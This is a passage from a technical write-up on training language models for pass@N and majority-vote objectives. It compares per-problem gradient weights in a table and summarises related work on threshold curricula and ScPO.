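For pass@$N$, which needs only one correct sample, the benefit is $N(1-p)^{N-1}$. The table shows the benefit for pass@$N$ and for majority voting with nine samples, where at least five must be correct to win the vote.

| Chance that one solution is right | Single answer | Vote of 9 | pass@9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.04 | 3.87 |
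| 50% | 1 | 2.46 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Training for single answers gives equal weight to an improvement on any problem. Training for pass@9 concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, and training for the vote concentrates on those where the vote is close. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes the same pattern and notes that training for the vote gives a model almost nothing to learn from if it solves almost none of the problems. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved when about 10% of the samples are correct, then raising that threshold to 50% as the model improves. With nine samples, a threshold of one correct solution is the same as pass@9, so training first makes correct answers appear among the samples and later makes them the majority.

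*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a related objective by comparing the result of a majority vote with and without one solution. Removing a solution usually changes the result only if the top two answers are nearly tied, so the objective depends on those two answers. The experiments include training a 70-billion-parameter model for majority voting on HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems.

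ScPO gives more weight to problems where one answer wins the vote clearly, because without gold labels a close vote is the most likely to be wrong. This makes its labels more reliable, but the model then learns least from the problems where a small change could turn a wrong majority into a right one.
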